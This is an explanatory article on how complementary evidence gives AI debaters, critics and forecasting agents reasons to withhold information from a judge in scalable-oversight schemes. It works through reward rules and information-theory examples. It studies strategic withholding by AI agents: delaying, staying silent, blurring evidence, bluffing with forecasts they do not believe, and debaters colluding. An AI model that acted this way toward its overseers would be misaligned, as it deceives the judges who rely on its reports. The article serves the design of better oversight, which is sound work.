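# How Complementary Evidence Creates Incentives to Withhold in AI Debate and Multi-Overseer Schemes

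## Partial evidence and how oversight schemes reward it

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check. In many proposals, several AI agents examine the work and report to a judge (a person or a weaker model), who reads the evidence and gives a verdict or a probability. This helps the judge only if the agents share what they know. Whether they do depends partly on how the evidence is spread among them and partly on what they are rewarded for.

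Suppose two AI reviewers examine a change to a program. One has traced the function that copies a user name into memory and knows that nothing checks the name's length. The other has read the network settings and knows that the name can come from anyone on the internet. Together, these facts mean that a stranger can overwrite the program's memory. Either fact alone would be harmless, because the program would either supply the name itself or check the name it received. If the judge gives each fact an independent 30 percent chance of being true, the judge at first puts the chance of a flaw at 9 percent. That estimate rises to 30 percent after the judge learns that either fact holds, and to 100 percent after the judge learns both. Evidence like this is called complementary because it is worth more together than apart. The reviewer who speaks first raises the judge's estimate by only 21 percentage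 points, while the second raises it by 70.

### Debate, critics and panels

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In a first experiment, two agents saw a handwritten digit and revealed single pixels of it to an image classifier, which acted as judge. With six pixels, the judge sided with the honest agent 88.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.4 percent accuracy when the pixels were picked at random. Debate has since been used in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a second copy attacked its solutions before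 a weaker judge. The solver learned to fool the judge less than one trained without an opponent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 human participants.

A critic has a narrower job, which is to read someone else's answer and report what is wrong with it. Earlier studies found that model-written critiques help people spot flaws in summaries and code, though critics sometimes invent flaws. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree with the answer, and found that its opening statement gave the judge almost all of the benefit. They suggest dropping the rebuttals to save computation. The critic would then also have no later turn to save a fact for, so a fact missing from the opening statement would stay missing.

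In a panel, several overseers review the same output and combine their views by vote or discussion. Carro and colleagues tried groups of three to seven judges, human and artificial. Adding members does little when they all make the same errors. For example, in *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges of correctness, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. The case for a panel looks stronger when its members know different things, as the two code reviewers do, but the result then depends on whether they share what they know.

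### Four ways to pay the agents

An agent's best choice usually depends on what the other agents do. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. A scheme can have several equilibria, just as everyone driving on the right and everyone driving on the left are both equilibria, and some can be much better for the judge than others. The idea applies even to a language model that never calculates its interests, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, and at an equilibrium it no longer pushes any agent towards a different strategy. Training may not reach an equilibrium, however. Irving and colleagues hoped it would, pointing to the success of self-play in Go, but knew of no theory that explains why it should converge.

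Standard debate uses a *winner takes all by verdict* reward rule. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge eight times and reward each side by its share of the votes, so a solver with six votes gets 0.75 and its opponent gets 0.25. Averaging makes the reward less noisy, but one side's gain is still the other's loss. Much of the rule's appeal is that nobody needs to know the truth to apply it. However, it rewards each side only for persuading the judge toward its own side. A reviewer arguing that the code is safe, who knows that user names come from the internet, has no reason to mention it.

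Rules that pay for probabilities need a way to stop exaggeration. Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 60 percent chance of a flaw, and earns whatever probability it gave to the outcome that turns out to be true. Reporting 60 percent earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. Reporting 100 percent earns 0.60, so the reviewer should overstate its case. A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because the expected payment is highest when the forecast is the forecaster's true belief. One such rule, the quadratic rule, appears in *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020): take twice the probability given to the actual outcome, then subtract the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast. For the same reviewer it gives:

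| Reported chance of a flaw | Score if there is a flaw | Score if there is none | Expected score at a true belief of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The other common choice, the log score, equals the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. It is also proper, and its penalty for confident errors has no limit.

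*Payment for improving a shared forecast* builds on such a score. The agents take turns revising one public forecast. Once the truth is known, each agent earns the score of its revised forecast minus the score of the forecast before it. This is a market scoring rule. Chen and Waggoner (2017) point out in *Informational Substitutes* that the intermediate scores cancel, so the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts. The split between agents, however, can depend on who goes first. In the code review, with the quadratic rule and a flaw that later proves real, the reviewer who moves the forecast from 9 to 30 percent earns 0.68, and the one who then moves it from 30 to 100 percent earns 0.98. The two facts are equally important and either reviewer could have gone first, yet the second earns nearly 50 percent more.

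Some AI proposals described as markets reward moving a forecast rather than improving it. In *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a person will think at the end of the procedure, and another writes text meant to change the person's mind as much as possible. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, built a version in which language models played both parts, and the model arguing, the trader, tried to shift the forecast as far as it could. Such a trader gains more from a misleading fact that moves the forecast a long way than from a true one that barely moves it.

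When nobody will learn the truth, a scheme can pay agents for agreeing with their peers. The simplest version pays agents whose answers match. In the code review, each reviewer holds one fact and puts the chance of a flaw at 30 percent. Asked for a yes or no, both say there is no flaw, and both are paid. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a more careful version called peer prediction. A separate model, which can be weak, predicts one participant's answer twice, with and without seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant is paid the gain in log score. If everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any participant more. This is a real advance over paying for matches, but the payment still depends on what one agent's evidence reveals about another's. In the code review,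 the two facts are independent, so learning one doesn't help predict the other, and an honest report earns zero, the same as an empty one.

The last scheme gives each agent *an equal share of a team score*. The judge makes a final forecast after hearing everyone, a proper scoring rule grades it against the truth, and the agents split the score. If both reviewers speak and the flaw is real, the forecast of 100 percent scores 1 and each gets 0.5. If one keeps quiet, the forecast stays at 30 percent and scores 0.02, so each gets 0.01 and the silent reviewer loses as much as its colleague. More generally, withholding evidence cannot raise an agent's expected share if the judge uses information correctly, because Chen and Waggoner prove that extra information never lowers the expected score of someone who does. The scheme also needs the truth to come out eventually. Grading by the judge's approval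 instead would be risky. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for acting honestly but rejected the idea because, without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

### Delay, silence, blurring and bluffing

Withholding means disclosing later, less, or less precisely than one could. The mildest form is delay, as when the reviewer who knows about the missing length check says nothing about it on its first turn and mentions it only after the other reviewer has spoken. If the process runs long enough, the judge still learns everything. If the judge stops early or has to act before then, delay is as harmful as never disclosing.

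Silence means never disclosing a fact, and an agent can gain from it even when everything it says is true. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who pays for information according to how useful it looks on arrival. The buyer initially gives an event a 10 percent probability. A first fact raises this to 40 percent, and a second fact, which puts the first in context, brings it back to 20 percent. A seller who knows both earns more by revealing only the first. Under a base-2 log score, the buyer would value the first fact alone at about 0.45 and the pair at about 0.06.

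An agent that blurs describes its evidence vaguely. For example, it might say "Input handling may deserve another look", which is true but nearly useless. Chen and Waggoner formalize this as garbling. Someone who knows the exact result of a die roll might announce only "small" or "large", or let chance decide which word to use. Human advisers also blur in consultancy, a simpler relative of debate in which one adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces many of the errors made by judges with human advisers to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

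An agent can also bluff by reporting against its own evidence to mislead those who report later, then profiting by correcting the error it caused. *The Structure of Signals* (2012) describes this in prediction markets, where a trader can misstate a probability early and profit in a later round. A reviewer could push the shared forecast down to 2 percent, wait for the other reviewer to react, and then produce the missing check. Bluffing is more limited when evidence is verifiable, meaning that an agent can hide it but not forge it. The reviewer can still post a forecast it does not believe, but it cannot point to a length check that does not exist.

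Agents sometimes omit facts for reasons that aren't strategic. Kenton and colleagues found that without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer fixed the imbalance but sometimes left critics without room to explain themselves. A critic may then omit a fact for lack of space, and a reviewer may notice a missing check but not mention it because it doesn't realise the check matters. From the outside, these omissions can look identical to strategic withholding. Changing the reward while holding the agent's knowledge and its room to speak fixed can distinguish them. If the fact now appears, the agent was withholding it because of the original reward. If it still doesn't, a better reward rule will probably not help, but a longer word limit or a more capable critic might.

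### Standard debate assumes shared knowledge

Most of the theory of AI debate does not cover cases like the two code reviewers, because it assumes that both debaters have the same full knowledge. In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, both agents saw the whole image. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) includes the assumption in its definition of debate, in which chance selects a state of the world and both debaters see it before they answer. The paper lists debaters with partial observations only as a possible extension. Experiments described as "information asymmetric" usually also give both debaters the same information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the term means that the two debaters share information the judge lacks.

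One of Kovařík and Carey's results depends on this assumption. It concerns debates in which each side can reveal a fixed number of facts. If the answer depends on no more facts than that, the debate reaches the truth, because either debater can reveal them all without the other's help. A debater with two turns who knew about both the missing check and the outside input would state both. If each debater knew only one of these facts, neither could state both alone, and the argument would fail.

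*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) is among the few papers to analyse private evidence directly. In its model, the judge commits in advance to a rule for choosing the winner, and each agent can make only the arguments that the facts allow. The judge errs less often when the side that ought to win has a larger advantage in available arguments. If the agents can see each other's available arguments, the best achievable error rate falls faster than any fixed power of that advantage. If they cannot, it falls only in proportion to the advantage, and in some cases no rule can do better. Private information can therefore raise the error rate even in a model that leaves out what two arguments might prove jointly.

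Even two copies of one model do not share knowledge perfectly. The players in Kenton and colleagues' training runs use the same weights, but each reasons in private before it speaks, so one can notice an error that the other misses. Irving and colleagues anticipated this and suggested letting each agent read the other's activations. That would help more with differences in what the agents have worked out than with differences in what they have had access to, because one agent's activations reveal a file's contents only if that agent has read the file and still represents the relevant detail.

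## What makes pieces of evidence complements or substitutes

The two code reviewers hold facts that are worth more together than apart. An example small enough to calculate by hand makes it easier to work out exactly when this happens. In this example, which we'll call the 60/40 pair, two agents each hold one bit, either 0 or 1. Each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.6, and the judge wants to know whether the bits differ.

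The bits differ with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the judge starts near even odds. Learning that one bit is 1 lowers the forecast to 0.40, because the bits then differ only if the other is 0. Learning that it is 0 raises the forecast to 0.60. The judge is still close to guessing after learning one bit, but knows whether the bits differ after learning both.

Papers on this subject more often use two fair coins. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), which measures value by the reduction in squared error, each coin alone is worth 0 and the two together are worth 1/4. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2023) uses fair coins to illustrate false consensus. Each agent forecasts 50 percent whatever its coin shows, so the agents agree immediately and nobody learns the answer that their coins jointly determine. The 60/40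 pair is nearly as complementary, but an honest forecast reveals the agent's coin, because an agent that announces 0.40 must hold a 1 and one that announces 0.60 must hold a 0.

### The value of a signal

Economists model a piece of evidence as a signal, meaning a random variable correlated in some way with the answer. A signal has no worth in itself, only worth to somebody who has to decide something. Chen and Waggoner therefore define the value V(A) as the expected score of the best decision after seeing signal A:

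V(A) = E[ max over d of E[ u(d, e) | A ] ]

Here u(d, e) is the payoff from decision d when the answer is e. The inner part is the expected payoff of the best decision given what A showed, and the outer expectation averages over everything A might have shown. V(∅) is the value with no evidence. Signal A adds V(A) − V(∅) for someone who knows nothing else, and signal B adds V(A, B) − V(A) for someone who already knows A.

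Suppose the judge of the 60/40 pair must guess yes or no, and earns one point for a correct guess. With no evidence, the best guess is "no", which is right 52 percent of the time. With one bit, the judge is right 60 percent of the time, and with both bits, the judge is always right. The first bit to arrive adds 0.08 points to the judge's expected score, and the second adds 0.40.

The decision can also be a forecast graded by a proper scoring rule. At a belief q, the expected base-2 log score is q log q + (1 − q) log (1 − q). It is −0.999 at the starting forecast of 0.48, −0.971 at either 0.40 or 0.60, and 0 at certainty. Learning the first bit raises the expected score by about 0.028, and learning the second raises it by about 0.971, nearly 35 times as much, although the two bits play identical roles in the question.

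For any decision problem, Chen and Waggoner construct a proper scoring rule that scores a forecast by the payoff that the best action under that forecast would have produced. A result that holds for all proper scoring rules therefore holds for every decision problem, including a judge's choice to approve or reject a piece of code.

### Increasing and diminishing added value

Two signals are complements if each adds at least as much when the other is already available:

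V(A, B) − V(A) ≥ V(B) − V(∅)

Let V be the value of having a given set of signals. Signals A and B are complements if V(A, B) + V(∅) ≥ V(A) + V(B), and substitutes if the inequality is reversed. The condition treats A and B alike, so if A complements B, then B complements A. With more than two signals, complementarity requires every signal to add at least as much value to a larger set as to any smaller set contained in it. Checking pairs is not enough. If the question is whether three fair coins show an odd number of heads, seeing one or two coins has no value, so any two coins meet the condition for substitutes. All three together do not, because seeing the third coin after the other two reveals the answer.

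Chen and Waggoner illustrate the difference with a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes, because each is less useful once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and the commuter needs both numbers to know how close they are.

Suppose two reviewers report the result of a fair coin toss, each with an independent 20 percent chance of error. The first report raises the judge's probability for the reported side from 50 to 80 percent. A second report raises it to 94 percent if it agrees and returns it to 50 if it disagrees. Under the log score, the first report adds 0.278 bits on average and the second adds 0.182, so the reports are substitutes because the second is worth less once the judge has the first.

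These definitions depend on the decision at hand, unlike an earlier proposal by Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013). *When are signals complements or substitutes?* counted two signals as complements only if each became more valuable with the other in *every* decision problem, and as substitutes only if each always became less valuable. It characterised both cases through a Blackwell comparison, a test of whether one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible purpose. Such a comparison can be made here between two lotteries. In one, a coin toss decides whether you see both signals or neither. In the other, it decides whether you see only A or only B. Dividing the inequality above by two shows that A and B are complements for every decision exactly when nobody would ever prefer the second lottery.

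Chen and Waggoner built on this approach but thought the requirement was too strong. Temperature and dew point may be complements for someone choosing whether to carry an umbrella and substitutes for someone choosing how warmly to dress. The share prices of two technology companies are complements for an investor choosing between the companies, but substitutes for an investor considering a fund that tracks the whole sector, since each price is a rough indicator of how the sector is doing.

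The requirement is especially hard for substitutes to meet. Suppose the judge with the two 80 percent reports can bet on the coin, winning 1 point if correct and losing 9 if wrong. The bet is worth taking only above 90 percent confidence. One report never makes the judge that confident, so it adds nothing by itself. The two reports agree and are right 64 percent of the time, and agree and are wrong 4 percent of the time, so the second report adds 0.64 − 9 × 0.04 = 0.28 points. The reports are substitutes under the log score but complements for this bet, because the judge will act only when nearly certain. A bet like this can make almost any evidence complementary. Chen and Waggoner prove that, if parts of signals count as well as whole ones, the only substitutes for every decision are signals so redundant that any one of them contains all the information in the full set.

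Complements for every decision are easier to find, and the 60/40 pair is an example. Chen and Waggoner show that two signals about a yes-or-no question are complements for every decision if together they always move the forecast at least twice as far from its starting point as either could alone. In the 60/40 pair, one bit moves the forecast by at most 0.12, from 0.48 to 0.60, while both bits together always move it by at least 0.48. No scoring rule can therefore turn the pair into substitutes with strictly diminishing value, which limits what a designer can achieve by changing the payments.

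### Whole signals and parts of signals

So far, we have assumed that an agent either reveals a signal in full or withholds it. An agent with detailed evidence usually has more options, and Chen and Waggoner define three versions of complements and substitutes to cover them.

The *weak* version, described above, considers only whole signals. It suits a person choosing which sensors to install or which datasets to buy. The *moderate* version also considers any fixed summary of a signal, such as whether a barometer reads above or below 30. A critic who knows the exact line of a bug but names only the file is giving a fixed summary. The *strong* version adds random summaries, such as the barometer reading plus noise, or a yes-or-no answer that the agent flips one time in five. For moderate or strong complements, the following must hold for every summary A′ of the relevant kind:

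V(A, B) − V(A) ≥ V(A′, B) − V(A′)

For complements, B must add more when the judge knows more of A. Strong complements are also moderate complements, and moderate complements are also weak complements. The same is true of substitutes. For the 60/40 pair, the weak and moderate versions are equivalent, because a fixed summary of a single bit can only reveal the bit or reveal nothing.

The strong version matters most when the evidence belongs to an agent with a stake in the outcome. The agent can blur its evidence to any degree, and the results about when agents wait or hurry to reveal evidence depend on what happens at every degree between revealing everything and revealing nothing.

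### The same definitions in terms of uncertainty

Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 and a settled question has 0. The expected log score of an honest forecast is minus the entropy of the answer, so under this score the value a signal adds is the uncertainty it removes. In the 60/40 pair, entropy falls from 0.999 to 0.971 with one bit and to 0 with both. Signals are complements when each removes more uncertainty the more you already know. Chen and Waggoner extend this to every decision problem by treating the negative of the expected score as a generalised entropy.

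The uncertainty that one variable removes about another is their mutual information, I(A; E) for a signal A and answer E. It works in both directions, so E tells you exactly as much about A as A tells you about E. Whether A and B are complements then depends on the sign of a single quantity, the interaction information:

I(A; B) − I(A; B | E)

The first term measures how much the signals reveal about each other before anyone knows the answer, and the second how much they reveal about each other afterwards. The information A and E jointly provide about B can be counted in two orders, so I(A; B) + I(B; E | A) = I(B; E) + I(A; B | E). Rearranging shows that the interaction information, I(A; B) − I(A; B | E), equals I(B; E) − I(B; E | A), which is the information B adds about E on its own minus what it adds once A is available. The signals are complements if this difference is negative and substitutes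 if it is positive, at least for whole signals under the log score. Some writers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.

At first, neither bit in the 60/40 pair provides information about the other. Once you know whether they differ, each bit determines the other, so the interaction information is 0 − 0.943 = −0.943 bits. The two reports on a fair coin tend to match, but only because both track the coin. If you already know how the coin landed, you can learn nothing more about one report from the other, and the interaction information is 0.096 − 0 = 0.096 bits.

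### Two kinds of independence

These two examples represent general classes. Under the log score, signals that are independent of each other are complements, because the first term of the interaction information is zero and the second cannot be negative. Signals that are independent *given the answer* are substitutes, because the second term is zero instead. Kong and Schoenebeck use "complements" and "substitutes" as names for these two classes, which is narrower than Chen and Waggoner's usage.

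The quadratic score helps explain why independent pieces of evidence are complementary rather than neutral. A signal's value under this score is proportional to the average squared distance it moves the forecast. In the 60/40 pair, if the judge already knows that bit A is 0, learning that bit B is 1 raises the forecast from 0.60 to 1, a move of 0.40. If the judge knows that A is 1, the same news lowers the forecast from 0.40 to 0, also a move of 0.40. A judge who doesn't know A has to average the rise and the fall, which nearly cancel, so the forecast falls by only 0.08. The squared move is therefore 0.16 when the judge knows A and 0.0064 when the judge doesn't.

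The argument works for any independent signals. Learning B leaves the odds of A unchanged, so the uninformed judge's move is the average of the informed ones, and the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares. Chen and Waggoner prove that independent signals are complements, in the strong sense, under any score whose measure of distance between forecasts is jointly convex, which includes the log and quadratic scores.

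Whether two signals are complements or substitutes can depend on the decision they inform. Suppose a judge can pay 0.75 for a ticket that pays 1 if at least one of two fair coins shows heads. Before the judge sees either coin, the ticket's expected payoff equals its price, so the expected gain from buying is zero. Seeing the first coin raises the judge's expected gain by 0.125, and seeing the second raises it by only 0.0625, so the coins are substitutes even though they are independent. If the judge instead reports a probability and is graded by the log score, the first coin adds 0.311 bits to the expected score and the second adds 0.5, so the same coins are complements.

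Chen and Waggoner prove that, under the log score, signals that are independent given the answer are substitutes in the strong sense. The value of B's report is the total uncertainty about what B will report, minus the noise, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the judge knew the answer. In the coin example, the noise is 0.722 bits whatever else the judge knows. The total uncertainty is 1 bit before A speaks and 0.904 bits afterwards, because A's report partly predicts B's. Subtracting the noise gives the earlier values of 0.278 and 0.182 bits. Any hint about A's report, even a random one, can only make B's more predictable, so it can't raise the value of B's report.

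A judge deciding when to stop listening should consider whether the evidence consists of substitutes or complements. Kong and Schoenebeck show that if agents' signals are independent given the answer, the total value of their unshared evidence is at most the sum of each piece's value on its own. So if each of ten agents could add at most 0.01 bits, all ten together could add at most 0.1 bits. This bound doesn't hold for complements, as in the fair-coin example, where each agent could add nothing alone but the agents together hold the entire answer.

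Overseers who read the same file and make separate mistakes closely resemble the coin reporters, while overseers who each read a different file are closer to the 60/40 pair if the answer depends on how the files fit together. Most real evidence is independent in neither sense, so we have to compare the two terms directly.

### The scoring rule can change the answer

The claim about signals that are independent given the answer is specific to the log score. Chen and Waggoner show this with a judge who starts with a strong opinion. Suppose the answer is "yes" with probability 0.9, and two reviewers again each report the answer with 80 percent accuracy. One "yes" report raises the forecast to 0.97, one "no" lowers it to 0.69, and two "no" reports lower it to 0.36.

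A judge who only has to guess yes or no gets nothing from one report, since even a "no" leaves "yes" the better guess. Two "no" reports reverse the guess, and the second report is worth 0.028 points on average. The quadratic score gives a milder version of the same pattern, about 0.030 for the first report and 0.038 for the second. The log score reverses it:

| Evidence | Log score: first signal, then second | Quadratic score: first signal, then second |
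|---|---|---|
| 60/40 pair | 0.028, 0.971 | 0.019, 0.480 |
| Code review, each fact 30% likely | 0.172, 0.264 | 0.038, 0.126 |
| Two 80% reports, starting from 50% | 0.278, 0.182 | 0.180, 0.085 |
| Two 80% reports, starting from 90% | 0.105, 0.085 | 0.030, 0.038 |

The quadratic score gives a move of ten percentage points the same weight wherever it happens, while the log score gives it more weight near certainty and less in the middle of the range. When the first report is "no", the second moves the forecast from 0.69 to either 0.90 or 0.36. These are the largest moves in the example, and they happen where the log score gives moves the least weight. Chen and Waggoner trace complementarity in general to how far each new signal moves beliefs and how sharply the expected score curves in the region where beliefs move.

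This result is worrying for oversight because serious flaws are usually rare, so a judge often starts out confident that a piece of work is fine. Two reviewers who each run the same imperfect check can then hold complementary evidence under the quadratic score, even though each reviewer's evidence makes sense on its own.

The code review example looks less lopsided in the table than in the description because the table's values are averages over every possible outcome. Seventy percent of the time, the first reviewer finds that the dangerous condition doesn't hold, so the code is safe and the second report is worth nothing. When the condition does hold, the second report is worth 0.42 under the quadratic score, compared with 0.038 at the start. Complementarity is defined by the average, but an agent that has seen its own evidence may know that its case is unusual.

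### Evidence that is partly both

One agent's evidence can contain both kinds at once. Chen and Waggoner construct an example with two questions, each of which has a yes-or-no answer decided by a fair coin. Both agents know the answer to the shared question. For the split question, each agent holds one fair bit, and the answer is whether the two bits differ. Suppose a correct guess on the shared question pays 1.1 points and a correct guess on the split question pays 1. What the second agent's evidence adds then depends on what the first agent has disclosed:

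| The first agent has disclosed | The second agent's evidence adds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.55 |
| Only the answer to the shared question | 0 |
| Only its bit for the split question | 1.05 |
| Everything | 0.50 |

The weak definition compares only the top and bottom rows, which makes the signals substitutes. If the shared question were worth 1 and the split one 1.1, the same signals would be weak complements. Neither label is much use for predicting behaviour because, as the middle rows show, the first agent can make the second agent's evidence worthless or nearly double its value by choosing which half to disclose. Under the moderate definition, these signals are neither complements nor substitutes.

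Even a single bit can be neither purely a complement nor purely a substitute. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, calculated the best strategy for a trader with one bit who trades both before and after a rival. The trader should at first reveal nothing in one numerical case, everything in another, and a deliberately noisy hint in a third. To give that hint, the trader always sends a particular message for one value of the bit and sends the same message 18 percent of the time for the other. Because a bit cannot be disclosed in parts, the mixture appears only with random summaries, which the strong definition adds. Chen and Waggoner leave open how hard it is in general to determine whether given signals are complements, substitutes or neither.

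### Measuring added information in human-AI teams

All of these calculations assume known probabilities, but with real agents, somebody has to estimate them from data. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, offer a way to do this for teams of people and AI models. They train one predictor on an agent's past decisions and another on those decisions plus a new signal, then compare the payoffs of the best decisions based on each. The difference estimates how much the signal could add to what the agent already uses.

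Guo and colleagues use "complementary" more loosely, for any information that adds something beyond another agent's decisions, even if it adds no more than it would alone. The second report on the fair coin qualifies because it adds 0.182 bits, even though the two reports are substitutes. Their framework also measures a signal's value on its own, so it can be used to apply the stricter test. The signal and the agent's decisions are complements if the signal adds more on top of those decisions than it does alone.

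In Guo and colleagues' main experiment, 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 percent, but one used two features whose meaning the experimenters had disguised from participants, so it offered more information they lacked. Participants reduced their errors slightly more with that model, by 6.24 percentage points against 5.96 with the other. The gap widened to 6.94 against 5.31 when the display also highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. The experimenters built the difference in information into the task, so the experiment demonstrates the measure under favourable conditions but doesn't show how often such gaps arise.

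They also applied the method to existing data. On chest X-rays, the radiologists' reports added information to all five AI models tested, and each model added information to the reports. On videos that might be deepfakes, the AI's predictions captured about 65 percent of the value of all the available information, and people working alone captured about 15 percent. People who could see the AI's predictions captured only about 30 percent, which means their final decisions left out much of the information in those predictions.

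The method infers what an agent knows from how its decisions vary, so it misses the most extreme complements. An agent that sees one of two fair coins and must forecast whether they match will say 50 percent every time. Because its forecast never varies, the other agent's coin appears to add nothing, even though the two coins together determine the answer.

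## Why agents paid for improving a forecast wait

When two signals are complements, each adds more if it comes after the other. A scheme that pays each agent for what its own report adds therefore gives both agents a reason to go second. The clearest case is the market scoring rule, in which agents take turns revising a shared forecast. Hanson (2003) proposed it in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, partly so that betting markets could work with very few traders. Researchers have since worked out when agents in such a market report immediately, when they wait and when they mislead each other.

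### The game turn by turn

A sponsor posts an opening forecast, which is the probability of the answer before any private evidence comes in. Each agent sees its own signal, and the agents then take turns in an order everyone knows. On its turn, an agent can replace the current forecast or pass. Once the truth comes out, each agent receives, for every forecast it posted, that forecast's score minus the score of the one it replaced.

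Let p₀ be the opening forecast, p₁ to p_T the forecasts after each turn, and S(p, e) the score of forecast p when the answer is e. The payments to all the agents add up to:

[S(p₁, e) − S(p₀, e)] + [S(p₂, e) − S(p₁, e)] + … + [S(p_T, e) − S(p_T−1, e)] = S(p_T, e) − S(p₀, e)

The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening forecast to the final one. A group therefore costs the sponsor no more than a single agent would for the same improvement, as Hanson (2007) notes in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. With a base-2 log score and an opening forecast of 50 percent, the sponsor of a yes-or-no question can lose at most 1 bit.

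An agent on its last turn does best by posting its true belief, because the scoring rule is proper and the agent cannot change what it has already earned. If the agents can work out each other's evidence from these last-turn forecasts, the final forecast reflects everything they know, whatever happened earlier. Their expected total reward is then fixed too. For the 60/40 pair it is 0.999 bits, which is all of the initial uncertainty.

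Timing can therefore change only how the agents split the money, and Alice gets whatever Bob doesn't earn. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) compare this split to bargaining over a surplus that the parties can only create together.

### Alice, Bob, Alice

In the smallest game where timing matters, Alice moves first, Bob moves second, and Alice moves again. Bob has only one turn, so he posts his honest forecast. Alice has to decide what to do with her first turn.

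Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one bit of the 60/40 pair, and Alice speaks first. She posts 40 percent if her bit is 1 and 60 percent if it is 0, which earns her 0.028 bits on average. Bob infers her bit from her forecast, compares it with his own, and moves the forecast to 0 or 100 percent, earning 0.971 bits. Alice has nothing left to add on the third turn.

Now suppose Alice passes. The forecast stays at 48 percent, and Bob moves it to 40 or 60 percent, earning 0.028 bits. Alice can then infer which bit he holds, so she moves the forecast to 0 or 100 percent and earns the 0.971 bits herself. By passing, she swaps her earnings with Bob's.

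The two 80 percent reports on a fair coin give the opposite result because the signals are substitutes. Alice's report is worth 0.278 bits if she goes first and only 0.182 bits if Bob does.

| Evidence and Alice's first move | Alice, turn 1 | Bob, turn 2 | Alice, turn 3 | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 pair, speaks | 0.028 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.028 |
| 60/40 pair, passes | 0 | 0.028 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
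| Two 80% reports, speaks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Two 80% reports, passes | 0 | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.182 |

A judge who can wait for all three turns learns the answer whether Alice speaks or passes. With the 60/40 pair, a judge who has to decide after the second turn is always right if Alice speaks, but right only 60 percent of the time if she passes.

Alice could also try something in between, such as giving a noisy hint on turn 1 and the rest on turn 3. Kong and Schoenebeck have a short argument that rules this out, on the assumption that agents can hide evidence but not lie about it. Let A and B be the two bits, E the answer, and S whatever summary of A Alice reveals on turn 1. Under the log score, her two turns earn her:

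I(S; E) + I(A; E | B, S)

S comes from A alone, so it is independent of B. Independent signals are complements under the log score, as shown in the previous section, so you learn at least as much about E from S when you already know B. Replacing I(S; E) with I(S; E | B) therefore cannot lower the total, which becomes I(S; E | B) + I(A; E | B, S) = I(A; E | B), or 0.971 bits. Alice earns the same amount by revealing nothing on turn 1, so no hint can earn her more than passing.

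If agents can post forecasts they don't believe, whether passing is an equilibrium also depends on how Bob would react if he expected Alice to pass and she instead posted 60 percent. If he took the forecast at face value and concluded that she holds a 0, Alice could post 60 percent while holding a 1. Bob would then become certain of the wrong answer, and she could correct him at a huge profit. If he ignored her forecast, an Alice who held a 0 could be paid for an honest early report and still earn her full payment on turn 3. Passing is an equilibrium only if Bob's reaction lies between these extremes.

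Bob can react to an unexpected forecast in a way that leaves Alice worse off than if she had passed, whether she holds a 0 or a 1. He starts out thinking there is a 60 percent chance that she holds a 1. Suppose she posts a forecast of 60 percent, and he lowers his estimate to 57 percent. If she holds a 0, she then earns 1.26 bits on average over her two turns, compared with 1.32 from passing. If she holds a 1, she earns 0.71 instead of 0.74. Similar calculations show that Bob has such a reaction to every other forecast she might post.

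### Honest reports and bluffs

*Bluffing and Strategic Reticence in Prediction Markets* (Chen, Reeves and colleagues, 2007) gave the first general results. It covered evidence that is independent given the answer, and gave an example of bluffing with evidence that is not. Dimitrov and Sami separately studied evidence that is independent outright. The 2010 paper combined the two lines of work and compared the two kinds of evidence under the log score.

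Chen and colleagues illustrate the first kind with a manufacturer that has used either good or bad materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are bad, and each customer knows only whether their own product broke. Their example of the second kind is an election. Each voter knows their own vote, the votes are arguably independent, and together they determine the result.

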